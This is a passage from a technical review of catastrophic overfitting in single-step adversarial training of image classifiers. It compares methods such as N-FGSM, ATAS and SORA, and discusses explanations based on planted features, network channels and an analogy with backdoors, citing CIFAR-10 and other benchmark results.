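| N-FGSM | +12 | 120 | 120 | 8 |
| N-FGSM | −14 | 94 | 94 | 8 |
| N-FGSM with clipping added | +12 | 120 | 108 | 0 |

Averaged over all noise values, the gradient step moves the pixel 6.9 levels under the random-start rule and 8 under N-FGSM. If N-FGSM clipped its results, the average would fall to 4, because half of its noise values lie outside the bound.

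### Accuracy and cost at each bound

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for PreAct ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts, with the same perturbation bound as in training.

| Bound | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, PGD | GradAlign, clean | GradAlign, PGD | PGD-10, clean | PGD-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.48 | 79.43 | 91.73 | 79.16 | 91.25 | 79.47 |
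| 4/255 | 88.44 | 67.09 | 88.76 | 67.13 | 88.34 | 68.29 |
| 6/255 | 84.72 | 56.62 | 85.67 | 56.27 | 84.79 | 58.85 |
| 8/255 | 80.58 | 48.12 | 81.90 | 48.14 | 80.71 | 51.33 |
| 10/255 | 75.98 | 41.56 | 77.54 | 40.75 | 76.13 | 45.02 |
| 12/255 | 71.46 | 36.43 | 73.29 | 34.51 | 71.24 | 39.93 |
| 14/255 | 67.11 | 32.11 | 68.01 | 30.36 | 66.70 | 36.02 |
| 16/255 | 63.18 | 27.67 | 61.30 | 26.64 | 62.11 | 32.22 |

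N-FGSM did not collapse at any of these bounds, while FGSM with a random start again collapsed at 10/255 and above. N-FGSM takes the same compute as FGSM, far less than GradAlign or PGD-10.

Between 8/255 and 14/255, N-FGSM has slightly lower clean accuracy than GradAlign and equal or slightly higher robust accuracy, so the two differ mostly in how they trade one for the other. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is also similar, with 44.36% for N-FGSM and 44.11% for GradAlign at 8/255, and 30.45% and 28.66% at 12/255. N-FGSM's main advantage is that it needs only a third of the computation.

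PGD-10 training has clean accuracy within about a point of N-FGSM's at every bound, but its lead in robust accuracy grows from 1.2 points at 4/255 to 4.6 at 16/255. A different balance between clean and robust accuracy can't explain that lead. The multi-step attack finds perturbations that are more useful for training, and the noise in N-FGSM doesn't make up for taking only one step.

### What the noise contributes

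At a bound of 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues varied the noise and the gradient step to separate their effects. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

| Largest noise | Step of 6/255 | Step of 8/255 | Step of 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 85.52 / 44.14 | 81.54 / 47.93 | 82.81 / 0.00 |
| 8/255 | 85.03 / 44.44 | 81.57 / 48.16 | 77.32 / 49.68 |
| 16/255 | 84.49 / 44.44 | 80.58 / 48.12 | 76.49 / 49.77 |

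Across each row, a longer step increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy until training collapses. Down each column, more noise hardly changes robust or clean accuracy, except in the last column, where it prevents the collapse. With noise of up to 8/255, training collapsed again at a step of 12/255. Without noise, longer steps never prevented collapse. The noise therefore keeps training stable, while the gradient step provides the robustness. Training on noisy images without an attack helped only against small perturbations.

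The shape of the noise made little difference. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave 80.44% clean accuracy and 48.34% accuracy under PGD at the default settings. But clipping lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, and lowered it more when the noise was stronger, as the pixel example would suggest.

N-FGSM takes a full step of ε from the point where it measures the gradient, so it does not weaken the attack. But where the random start works, N-FGSM is not clearly a better attack. At 8/255, the random-start network had 84.05% clean accuracy and 46.08% under PGD. Interpolating between the first two cells of the table's last row gives about 45% under PGD for an N-FGSM network with the same clean accuracy. The advantage of N-FGSM is that it still works at bounds where the random start fails.

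The default noise was not always enough. PreAct ResNet-18 needed noise of up to 3ε on SVHN at 12/255, and a Wide ResNet needed up to 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. On SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, the Wide ResNet did better with the gradient step shortened to 8/255, though this does weaken the attack.

It is less clear why noise stabilizes training. After N-FGSM training, the loss along the attack direction was smooth and nearly linear, much as it was after GradAlign training, so strong noise seems to have the same effect as a linearity penalty. This doesn't explain how noise produces that effect.

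### Images that fail partway along the step

After a collapse, the network can classify an image correctly after the full FGSM step but misclassify it after a smaller step in the same direction. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) measured how often this happens. They took images that the network classified correctly both before the attack and after the full FGSM step, and tested 100 points in between. They defined distortion as the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of those points.

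In 200 epochs of random-start training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, distortion first appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD-7 fell sharply. Around epoch 45, the distortion disappeared and robustness recovered. Shortly after epoch 70, the distortion returned and robustness fell again, this time for the rest of training. PGD-2 training and TRADES showed no distortion at any point.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the direction of the single-step attack is still useful and that the fixed size is the problem. Their method searches along the step:

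1. Compute the perturbation with a random start, as usual.
2. Run the network on $c$ evenly spaced points between the original image and the fully perturbed one.
3. Train on the nearest point that the network misclassifies. If there is none, train on the full perturbation.
4. If the network already misclassifies the noisy image from which the attack starts, train on the original image instead.

Suppose the full perturbation is 8/255 and $c$ is 3, so the points lie at about 2.7, 5.3 and 8. If the network fails between 3 and 6, the search finds the point at 5.3 and the network trains on it. If it fails only between 3 and 5, none of the three points falls in that range, and the network trains on the harmless full perturbation.

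The search needs only forward passes, which take less time and memory than computing gradients. The table shows the results, in per cent, after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| GradAlign | 83.9 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 13.6 |
| Search along the step, c = 3 | 87.7 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
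| PGD-2 | 86.6 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |

In these runs, the search beat GradAlign on both accuracies, but this may not mean it is a better attack, because the long training schedule hides differences between the attacks. All the robust accuracies are low because the networks trained for so long without early stopping. The search method reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD-7 on training images, so its 33.9% on test images mostly reflects robust overfitting.

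The weakening is clearer in shorter runs. When de Jorge and colleagues trained for 30 epochs at 8/255 and tuned the method for robust accuracy, it reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 33.01% accuracy under PGD, compared with 81.90% and 48.14% for GradAlign. At 16/255, its clean accuracy was 90.45% and its robust accuracy was 1.88%. They then tried multiplying the random-start perturbation by a random fraction instead of searching for the point of failure. This avoided the collapse at every bound and produced more robust models than the search on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

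Much of this comes from how the method chooses the point. Kim and colleagues set out to find the highest loss along the step, but their algorithm takes the nearest misclassified point, where the loss is usually lower. The method is nearly the same as friendly adversarial training with τ = 0, restricted to a straight line, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

Even so, a smaller average perturbation doesn't explain how the method prevented the collapse at 8/255. As a control, Kim and colleagues recorded the method's average perturbation size in each epoch and used it as the bound for ordinary random-start training. That run collapsed, so the same average size prevented collapse only when the size varied from image to image.

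### Smaller steps for images with large gradients

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) chose the perturbation size for each image based on the length of its gradient. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average gradient length in a run that did not collapse, then deliberately caused a collapse by training a new ResNet-18 with a step of 14/255 and a bound of 8/255. The loss became distorted first for the tenth of the images with the largest gradients, peaking in the middle of the permitted region. It was much less distorted for the tenth with the smallest gradients.

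They also trained separate networks on the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the largest or the smallest gradients, using the same number of weight updates for every network. None collapsed at 8/255 with a step of 10/255. As the step grew longer, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone because it shows that the choice of training images affects whether a network collapses.

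Their method, ATAS, keeps a running average $v_i$ of the squared gradient length for each image and sets the step to

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}}$$

where γ and $c$ are constants. If $c$ is 1 and γ is 20/255, an image whose typical gradient length is 1 gets a step of 10/255, and one with a length of 4 gets a step of 4/255.

An attack that uses a short step from a random start might never reach the edge of the image's permitted region. ATAS therefore starts each attack from the perturbation it found for the same image in the previous epoch, as the earlier method ATTA did. With a step of 2/255, the perturbation can then move from the centre to the edge of an 8/255 region in four epochs. The attack already computes the gradients, so ATAS adds negligible computation, but it has to store a perturbation for every training image.

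ATAS weakens the attack on some images and strengthens it on others. In a version that kept the ordinary random start, the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the 8/255 of the fixed-step run, although clipping removes part of the longest steps. A Wide ResNet trained this way did not collapse. Huang and colleagues report higher accuracy for ATAS than for earlier single-step methods under PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their proof that adaptive steps converge faster than fixed ones assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the input, which is not true of deep networks.

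Gradient length may partly be a proxy for confidence. The gradient of cross-entropy tends to grow as the probability of the true class falls, so many images with large gradients are probably hard for the network to classify. Zhao and colleagues used a similar rule based on confidence, giving low-confidence images a smaller bound.

### Choosing the norm

FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, even where the gradient is close to zero. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, argue that this causes trouble when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. Their attack limits the $\ell_p$ norm of the perturbation instead, which is $\left(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, and as p grows it approaches the largest single change. The single-step attack for a gradient $g$ is

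$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

At q = 1 the exponent is zero and the formula gives FGSM. At q = 2 the perturbation is proportional to the gradient.

With a fixed p, they faced a trade-off on CIFAR-10. Values of 32 and above made the network more robust at first but led to a collapse, while low values were stable but gave less robustness. The threshold also differed between datasets, so they let p depend on how concentrated each image's gradient is. They measure this with a version of the participation ratio, which physicists use to estimate how many places a quantum particle is spread across:

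$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

For a gradient with $d$ entries, it ranges from 1, when a single entry is nonzero, to $d$, when all have the same size. It also gives the angle θ between the gradient and the FGSM direction, since $\cos\theta=\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$. The method chooses q so that this angle shrinks by a small fraction β, using the approximation

$$q=1+\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)/\cos\theta-1}{\Delta H}$$

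The entropy gap ΔH is another measure of how unevenly the gradient is spread. If $\rho_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the sum of absolute gradient values, ΔH is the unweighted average of $-\log\rho_i$ minus its average weighted by $\rho_i$.

A gradient with the four entries 9, 1, 1 and 1 shows how the rule works:

1. The participation ratio is 12²/84, or about 1.7 out of a possible 4, and θ is about 49 degrees.
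2. The entropy gap is about 1.1.
3. With β = 0.1, q comes to about 1.09, which corresponds to p of about 12.5.
4. At a bound of 8, FGSM would change all four pixels by 8. The new attack changes the first by about 7.8 and the others by about 6.5.

The formula changes no pixel by more than ε and most pixels by less, so it always produces a smaller perturbation than FGSM. Earlier experiments had shown that FGSM training at 8/255 avoids catastrophic overfitting if the step is a little shorter. Comparing the formula's perturbations with FGSM perturbations shortened to the same length would show whether shape matters as well as size.

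The observation that led to the method also compared attacks of very different sizes. Mehouachi and Jabari saw training collapse under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 but not under an $\ell_2$ bound of 32/255. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 443/255, nearly fourteen times that $\ell_2$ bound. When de Jorge and colleagues matched the sizes, FGSM training with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks collapsed too. The participation ratio drops sharply when a collapse begins, but this doesn't show that concentration causes the collapse.

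The accuracy results are mixed. This table gives results in per cent for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, as Mehouachi and Jabari measured them.

| Bound | Test attack | Adaptive norm, clean | Adaptive norm, robust | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | PGD | 81.67 | 51.31 | 81.64 | 49.51 |
| 8/255 | AutoAttack | 79.81 | 42.43 | 74.73 | 41.65 |
| 12/255 | PGD | 72.84 | 41.09 | 72.18 | 36.82 |
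| 12/255 | AutoAttack | 71.12 | 32.13 | 62.56 | 30.17 |

When tested with PGD, networks trained with the adaptive norm are more robust than those trained with N-FGSM at the same clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the lead is smaller and the N-FGSM baseline is doubtful. N-FGSM's clean accuracy is seven to ten points lower in the AutoAttack rows than in the PGD rows. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the test attack, so the two tests must have used different networks. De Jorge and colleagues used a smaller network and got better AutoAttack results from N-FGSM, with 80.36% clean and 44.36% robust accuracy at 8/255, and 71.03% clean and 30.45% robust accuracy at 12/255. Compared with those results, the adaptive norm is behind at 8/255 and 1.7 points ahead at 12/255.

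On SVHN at 8/255, the adaptive norm reached 56.72% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.64% for N-FGSM and the 52.08% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion got from PGD-10 training on the same architecture. A single-step method with smaller perturbations would not normally beat multi-step training. The difference may come from the training recipe or from gradient masking, and a PGD test alone isn't enough to determine which. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, the method reached 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but only with a noisy start and an extra loss term.

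### Step sizes from reused gradients

*SORA* examines a collapsed network at many step sizes, both along the attack direction and against it. Along the FGSM direction, accuracy was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255. In the opposite direction, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting", meaning that the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes.

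Its remedy, also called SORA, estimates how far the loss keeps rising along the attack direction. This takes the gradient at two points, before and after the step. Single-step training already computes the first for the attack. It gets the second almost for free, by carrying the backward pass of the weight update one layer further, to the pixels. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the two gradients and $p$ the signs of $g$. The ratio

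$$r=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

compares the slope after the step with the slope before it. If the slope changes at a constant rate, a step of length α implies that the loss peaks at α/(1 − r). With the loss $4t(1-t)$, for example, the slope is 4 at the start and 2 after a step of 0.25. The ratio is 0.5, which puts the peak at 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, the correct answer.

In practice, the method simplifies this rule by replacing α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 (about 5/255), and capping the result at 2ε. At a bound of 8/255, a ratio of 0 gives a maximum step of 5/255, a ratio of 0.5 gives 10/255, and anything above about 0.68 gives the cap of 16/255. The method averages the ratio over past batches and uses one maximum step for the whole next batch, so unlike ATAS it does not adapt to individual images. For each pixel value, it then draws a separate random step between zero and that maximum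 and adds it to a random start, without clipping the total to ε.

On CIFAR-10, the step limit stayed at the cap for nearly the whole run, so the second-order information hardly affected the attack. A random FGSM step between 0 and 2ε is equivalent to a fixed step of ε plus noise of up to ε in either direction. The random start added more noise, and nothing was clipped, so the attack was very close to N-FGSM.

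PathMNIST, a set of medical images, is a better test because the limit kept changing there. At 8/255, SORA had 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM had 74.86% and 1.90%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA had 57.26% and 18.56%, while N-FGSM had 49.38% and 15.52%. The comparison used one fixed configuration per method across all datasets, which favours methods that need little tuning. But a search over settings for several competing methods found none that did well on PathMNIST without doing much worse elsewhere.

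Removing parts of the method on PathMNIST gave the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Version | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.69 | 57.51 | 45.56 |
| Without random steps for each pixel | 85.67 | 58.89 | 45.35 |
| With the step size clamped | 86.82 | 52.02 | 34.08 |
| Without the adaptive step size | 89.93 | 28.30 | 17.23 |

The random steps made almost no difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that the network overfits to particular sizes, although the random start may already vary the perturbations enough. Removing the adaptive step size had the largest effect, raising clean accuracy by five points and lowering robust accuracy by 28 points, as if the attack had become much weaker. When the loss is strongly curved, a shorter step can make the attack stronger because it does not overshoot the peak.

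## Causing the collapse on purpose with planted image features

The methods so far change the attack or the loss but not the training images. In *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) kept plain FGSM training and altered the images until training collapsed at perturbation bounds where it normally succeeds. In an ordinary run, the data, the attack and the network all influence each other, so watching the run cannot show which of them causes the collapse. If training collapses when only the data are changed, that change must have caused the collapse.

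### The planted pattern

They added a faint pattern to every image, using one pattern per class:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

Here $v(y)$ is the pattern for class $y$, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and β is its strength. With β = 8/255, every pixel value moves up or down by eight levels. All frog images get the same pattern, and all deer images get a different one. The test images get patterns too, unless stated otherwise.

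The patterns consist of broad light and dark areas. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built them from slowly varying waves so that they would overlap with what is already in the photographs, which also contain a lot of slow variation.

The strength β determines whether an attack can erase the pattern. Suppose the pattern raises a pixel value by 4. An attack with a bound of 6 can turn this into a drop of 2, which another class's pattern might also produce. If the pattern raises the value by 8, the same attack can only reduce the increase to 2. This suggests that a pattern stronger than the bound might be enough for robust classification.

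But the network sees only the sum of pattern and photograph, and a photograph can partly resemble the wrong pattern. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues analysed this for two classes with opposite patterns, $u$ and $-u$, and a linear classifier that measures only how well an image matches $u$. If no photograph matches $u$ or $-u$ by more than γ, the classifier resists every perturbation of Euclidean length

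$$\varepsilon\le\beta-\gamma$$

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, the pattern resists perturbations up to 0.5. A perturbation of 0.6 can defeat it on some images, even though the pattern's strength is greater than 0.6. In this range, the pattern predicts the class perfectly on unattacked images but isn't robust by itself.

### Where training collapses

They trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at four perturbation bounds, varying the pattern strength β from zero to about 25/255. They tested each network at its training bound, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and averaged the results over three seeds. At 4/255 and 6/255, training did not collapse without a pattern, but when a pattern was added, the result depended on β.

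| Strength of the pattern | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the bound | About the same as without a pattern | About the same as without a pattern |
| Slightly above the bound | Nearly 100% | Zero |
| Far above the bound | Nearly 100% | High |

Training collapsed only when the planted pattern was of intermediate strength. A weak pattern had no effect because the network did not use it, and a strong one was enough for robust classification.

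When the perturbation bound was 2/255, training did not collapse at any pattern strength. A pattern with strength close to the bound therefore causes collapse only if the bound is also large enough, presumably because the loss can curve less within a smaller region. At 8/255, training collapsed at most strengths, but it usually collapses at that bound even without a planted pattern, so this result is weak evidence of the pattern's effect. Other sets of patterns gave similar results, as did attacks limited by Euclidean length.

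Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then looked closely at one combination, β = 8/255 and a bound of 6/255. FGSM training collapsed around epoch 10, but PGD-10 training on the same images produced a robust network. The patterned images can therefore be learned robustly, and the collapse required both the pattern and the single-step attack.

### The proposed chain of events

Their explanation has three steps:

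1. The network learns the pattern first because it is easy. The pattern alone does not withstand the attack, so training adds features from the photographs.
2. Combining the two kinds of feature requires a more curved function, so the loss becomes less linear around each image.
3. The curvature makes FGSM miss the harmful perturbations. Nothing then penalizes relying on the pattern alone, and the network stops using the photographs' features. The loss stays curved, which keeps the attack harmless.

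To find out which features a network used, they tested it on three versions of the test set: one with the right patterns, one with no patterns, and one with patterns from other classes. In the last version, a photograph of a frog might carry the deer pattern, so the network would predict "deer" if it used the pattern and "frog" if it used the photograph.

| Training | Right patterns | No patterns | Wrong patterns |
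|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without attacks | Nearly 100% | Close to guessing | Almost zero |
| PGD-10 | Higher than without patterns | Well above guessing | Above guessing |
| FGSM before the collapse | Similar to PGD-10 | Similar to PGD-10 | Similar to PGD-10 |
| FGSM after the collapse | High | Drops | Drops |

Networks given ordinary training used only the pattern, while those given PGD training used both the pattern and the photograph. Networks given FGSM training started like the PGD-trained ones and ended like the ordinarily trained ones, as the first and third steps predict.

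Clean accuracy rises during a collapse on unmodified CIFAR-10, but here accuracy on images without patterns fell. Both results make sense if a collapsed network goes back to using whatever predicts the training labels most easily, which is the pattern in the patterned data and must be something in the photographs in unmodified data.

For the second step, they tracked how sharply the loss bends in its most curved direction, averaged over 100 training images. This curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD before epoch 10. It then levelled off under PGD but increased sharply under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. Rising curvature is therefore a normal part of robust training on these images, and only PGD, the multi-step attack, limits it. The rise also began before the collapse, so it is less likely to be merely an after-effect.

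To track how the networks' internal features changed, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to recognize the original photographs from the output of each network's second-to-last layer. Under PGD, this classifier's accuracy rose with the curvature. Under FGSM, it rose at the same pace until the collapse and then declined, although the curvature stayed high.

Before the collapse, the FGSM perturbations resembled the planted patterns, which an effective attack on these networks would target. Afterwards they looked like noise, even though the networks now depended almost entirely on the patterns.

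### Why combining features can require curvature

The second step is the least obvious, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues supported it with an artificial classification problem. Each data point consists of a number and a string of bits, and its label is 1 if the number is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. A classifier can therefore get every label right by checking only the number.

About half the points lie within ε of the threshold, so an attack can push them across it. For these points, the bits also give the label, which is 1 if a certain subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. If the classifier rounds each bit to 0 or 1, an attack smaller than 0.5 cannot change the result. The other points lie at least 2ε from the threshold, but their bits give the wrong label. A robust classifier therefore has to use the number for points far from the threshold and the bits for points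 near it.

Checking whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd is highly non-linear. With two bits, the count is odd only if exactly one of them is 1, and no weighted sum of the two can express that. For $k$ bits, a polynomial needs degree $k$. The accurate classifier in this problem is a single comparison, while the robust one is strongly curved. This example proves that a problem can have this property, but photographs need not resemble it.

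### Removing the overlap

If the collapse comes from combining pattern and photograph, it should disappear when combining them does not help the network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by removing each photograph's components along the patterns before adding the pattern for its class. With one pattern per class, this removes at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

In terms of the linear classifier above, γ is now zero, so any pattern stronger than the bound is enough for robust classification and there is no intermediate range. The runs used bounds from 2/255 to 8/255 and patterns of up to about 10/255, and none collapsed. The networks did not use the pattern when it was weaker than the bound, and did not use the photograph when the pattern was stronger. At β = 8/255 and a bound of 6/255, curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD, and the internal features never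 became good for recognizing the original photographs.

This is the best evidence for the second step, because the pattern was as strong as in the runs that collapsed. However, the control may have done more than remove the interaction, since it also prevented the collapse at 8/255, where FGSM training usually fails on unmodified images. The removed components are smooth variations in brightness and colour, which may themselves contribute to the collapse on natural data.

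### From planted patterns to ordinary photographs

The experiment proves that changing the data can cause catastrophic overfitting even when the network, attack and bound are held fixed. The title of the longer version, *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), describes the claim accurately. The experiment does not show that such features cause every collapse.

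The planted pattern differs from natural features in ways that could matter. It appears in every image of its class at exactly the same strength and always indicates the correct class, whereas natural features vary in strength and are only partly reliable. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues planted their own feature because they consider it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to separate the easy features of a real image dataset from the complex ones.

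A planted pattern causes collapse only when its strength is close to the bound, whereas plain FGSM training on natural CIFAR-10 images collapses at every tested bound above about 6/255. The explanation is consistent with this difference if photographs contain useful features of many strengths, so that some are always close to the bound, but the experiment does not test that.

Studies of images without planted features provide some indirect support. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) approximates trained networks with models that are easier to analyse. It concludes that a collapsed network uses only non-robust features to classify attacked images, but that the reason it learns them is unclear. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found that collapsed networks lose features shared between classes. This also fits, because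 a planted pattern belongs to a single class, so a network that goes back to relying on it loses shared features too.

These findings describe the collapsed network and could equally have another cause. Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights, without referring to features in the data. The two accounts may be compatible, since the network's tendency to learn an easy feature could be one reason the weights drift, but neither study tested this.

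### Separate channels inside the network

A second line of research looked for the cause in the network's channels, the separate feature maps that a convolutional layer produces. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He et al., 2023) proposed that the network learns to recognize information that the attack adds to the image. The paper found that channels responding to this information become dominant during the collapse, while channels responding to the photograph are suppressed.

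*Catastrophic Overfitting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identified such channels by comparing each channel's output on clean and attacked images. In a collapsed ResNet-18, the two outputs differed greatly in a few channels and hardly at all in most. Those few channels were the same across attacked images. In a stable network, the differences were close to zero in every channel.

When they set the outputs of these channels to zero, the network correctly classified many more attacked images and lost only a little clean accuracy. They concluded that the attack leaves the information about the photograph largely intact but drowns it out. However, they had computed the attacks against the complete network, so the result shows only that those perturbations work through a few channels. A new attack on the reduced network might work through others. The channels also help classify clean images,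 since removing them always affected clean accuracy.

The same group also caused a collapse on purpose using unmodified images. They trained at 8/255 with a method that is normally stable at that bound, but added a loss term with two parts. One part rewarded the network for classifying attacked images correctly without a chosen set of channels, and the other rewarded large differences between clean and attacked images in those channels. Training collapsed when the set contained 10% of the channels in one layer, but not when it contained 1%. At 20%, training failed to converge. A collapse therefore does not require a planted pattern, though this loss term directly rewards the symptom the researchers had observed.

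They then argued that a collapsed network could be useful, because it classifies clean images well and random noise disrupts the attacks that defeat it. They trained a network at 16/255 until it collapsed and added noise of up to 16/255 to its test images. The network reached 88.45% accuracy on clean images and, against attacks of up to 16/255, 58.48% under PGD-50 and 43.53% under AutoAttack. These robust accuracies are far higher than those of PGD-trained networks at that bound, but they probably overstate the network's robustness. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many random draws, and the reported tests do not include such an attack.

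### The comparison with backdoors

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and labels them all as one class. The trained network works normally on ordinary images but predicts that class whenever the trigger is present. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that catastrophic overfitting is similar, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger.

They think the closer match is "unlearnable" data, in which every training image carries a perturbation and keeps its correct label. Networks trained on such data learn the perturbations and do badly on clean images. Similarly, ordinary training on images with the patterns planted by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues left accuracy close to chance on images without them. On this view, a collapsed network keeps its clean accuracy because FGSM produces a much weaker trigger.

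For their first piece of evidence that the pathways are separate, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at 16/255 and compared the directions of its FGSM perturbations across classes. Each class had its own typical directions at epoch 5, before the collapse, but the classes overlapped completely at epoch 20, after it. They infer that by then the gradient passes mainly through a separate pathway that handles attacks. But perturbations that have become noise would overlap in the same way, so this result does not distinguish a separate pathway from a badly curved loss.

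The overlap is also hard to reconcile with the second claim, that the perturbations contain a trigger specific to each class. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation. To detect it, they kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and rewarded the network when new perturbations differed from their class average, which should stop any shared component from building up.

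The extra term prevented the collapse in every combination of two networks, two datasets and two training methods. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255, it raised final accuracy under PGD-50 from 0.00% to 21.00% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.80% to 73.34%.

This shows that the term works, but it may not work by removing a trigger, because several unrelated penalties also prevent the collapse. A more direct test would add a class's average perturbation to new images and check whether the network assigns them to that class. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extract the triggers and use them to induce a collapse.

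One measurement by Zhao and colleagues also counts against a simple version of the idea. Perturbations of images within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, though a shared trigger should make them more alike. However, the network's predictions on those images were more uniform under FGSM training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the PGD perturbations were more alike because PGD finds more meaningful directions, which images of the same class share.

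### Repairing a collapsed network

If a collapsed network resembles one with a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors should help. Zhao and colleagues interrupted FGSM training after a collapse, trained on clean images for one epoch and then resumed. Some versions first reset the early layers to random weights. They tested this with random-start FGSM and with FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from a running average of earlier perturbations. The table shows the final accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The last row is for a penalty applied throughout training rather than a repair after collapse.

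| Treatment | Random start: clean / PGD-50 / AutoAttack | Stable runs | FGSM-MEP: clean / PGD-50 / AutoAttack | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.80 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0 of 3 | 82.37 / 3.12 / 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Fine-tune all layers | 73.79 / 21.75 / 15.11 | 3 of 3 | 58.25 / 28.62 / 20.15 | 3 of 3 |
| Fine-tune early layers only | 78.43 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0 of 3 | 49.03 / 27.13 / 20.75 | 1 of 3 |
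| Reset and freeze early layers, fine-tune the rest | 72.82 / 21.87 / 15.22 | 3 of 3 | 49.03 / 27.17 / 20.78 | 1 of 3 |
| Reset early layers, fine-tune all layers | 72.82 / 21.98 / 15.28 | 3 of 3 | 55.74 / 29.37 / 21.04 | 3 of 3 |
| Penalty on outlying weights | 74.84 / 22.70 / 15.70 | 3 of 3 | 65.33 / 32.73 / 22.21 | 3 of 3 |

Fine-tuning all layers restored robustness in every run, and resetting the early layers beforehand added little. The repaired random-start network did better than the best network from before the collapse, which had 54.69% clean accuracy and 17.85% under PGD-50. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the collapse tends to recur after a repair, so the runs they count as stable may have needed several repairs.

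Clean images help repair a collapsed network even though it is already training on nearly clean data. Under the trigger account, they help because they lack the trigger, which the FGSM images still contain. Under the account of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, a curved loss helps the network during training on FGSM images by keeping the attack harmless, but the network gains nothing from it on clean images. Both accounts can explain the repair, so it doesn't favour either one.

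For a lasting remedy, Zhao and colleagues looked at the weights. Collapsed networks had some weights far from the average of their layer, and the researchers suspect that these form the attack pathway. Their penalty for each weight $w$ in a convolutional layer is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w+\alpha}-\eta\right)|w-\bar w|$$

where $\bar w$ is the average absolute weight in the layer, η is 10 and α is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose $\bar w$ is 0.02. For a weight of 0.10, the exponential factor is $e^{4-10}$, or about 0.002, so the penalty is negligible. For a weight of 0.30, the factor is $e^{14-10}$, or about 55.

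Simpler ways of limiting weights worked less well than the new penalty, which kept all three runs stable with both training methods. The usual penalty on squared weights did not prevent a late loss of robustness, and clipping large weights left training unstable and liable to collapse again. Accuracy with the new penalty was close to that of the group's 2024 method, which penalizes differences between channel outputs.

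Zhao and colleagues also tried the penalty on unlearnable data, using ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images with class-specific perturbations. With perturbations of 6/255, the penalty raised accuracy on clean test images from 10.05% to 86.48%, nearly matching adversarial training in less than half the time. This is some support for treating the two problems as related, since the same penalty works on both. At 8/255, however, it reached only 46.57%, compared with 86.32% for adversarial training. They explain that a network can link a strong perturbation to its label without any unusual weights.

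## Tracking the weights through the collapse, batch by batch

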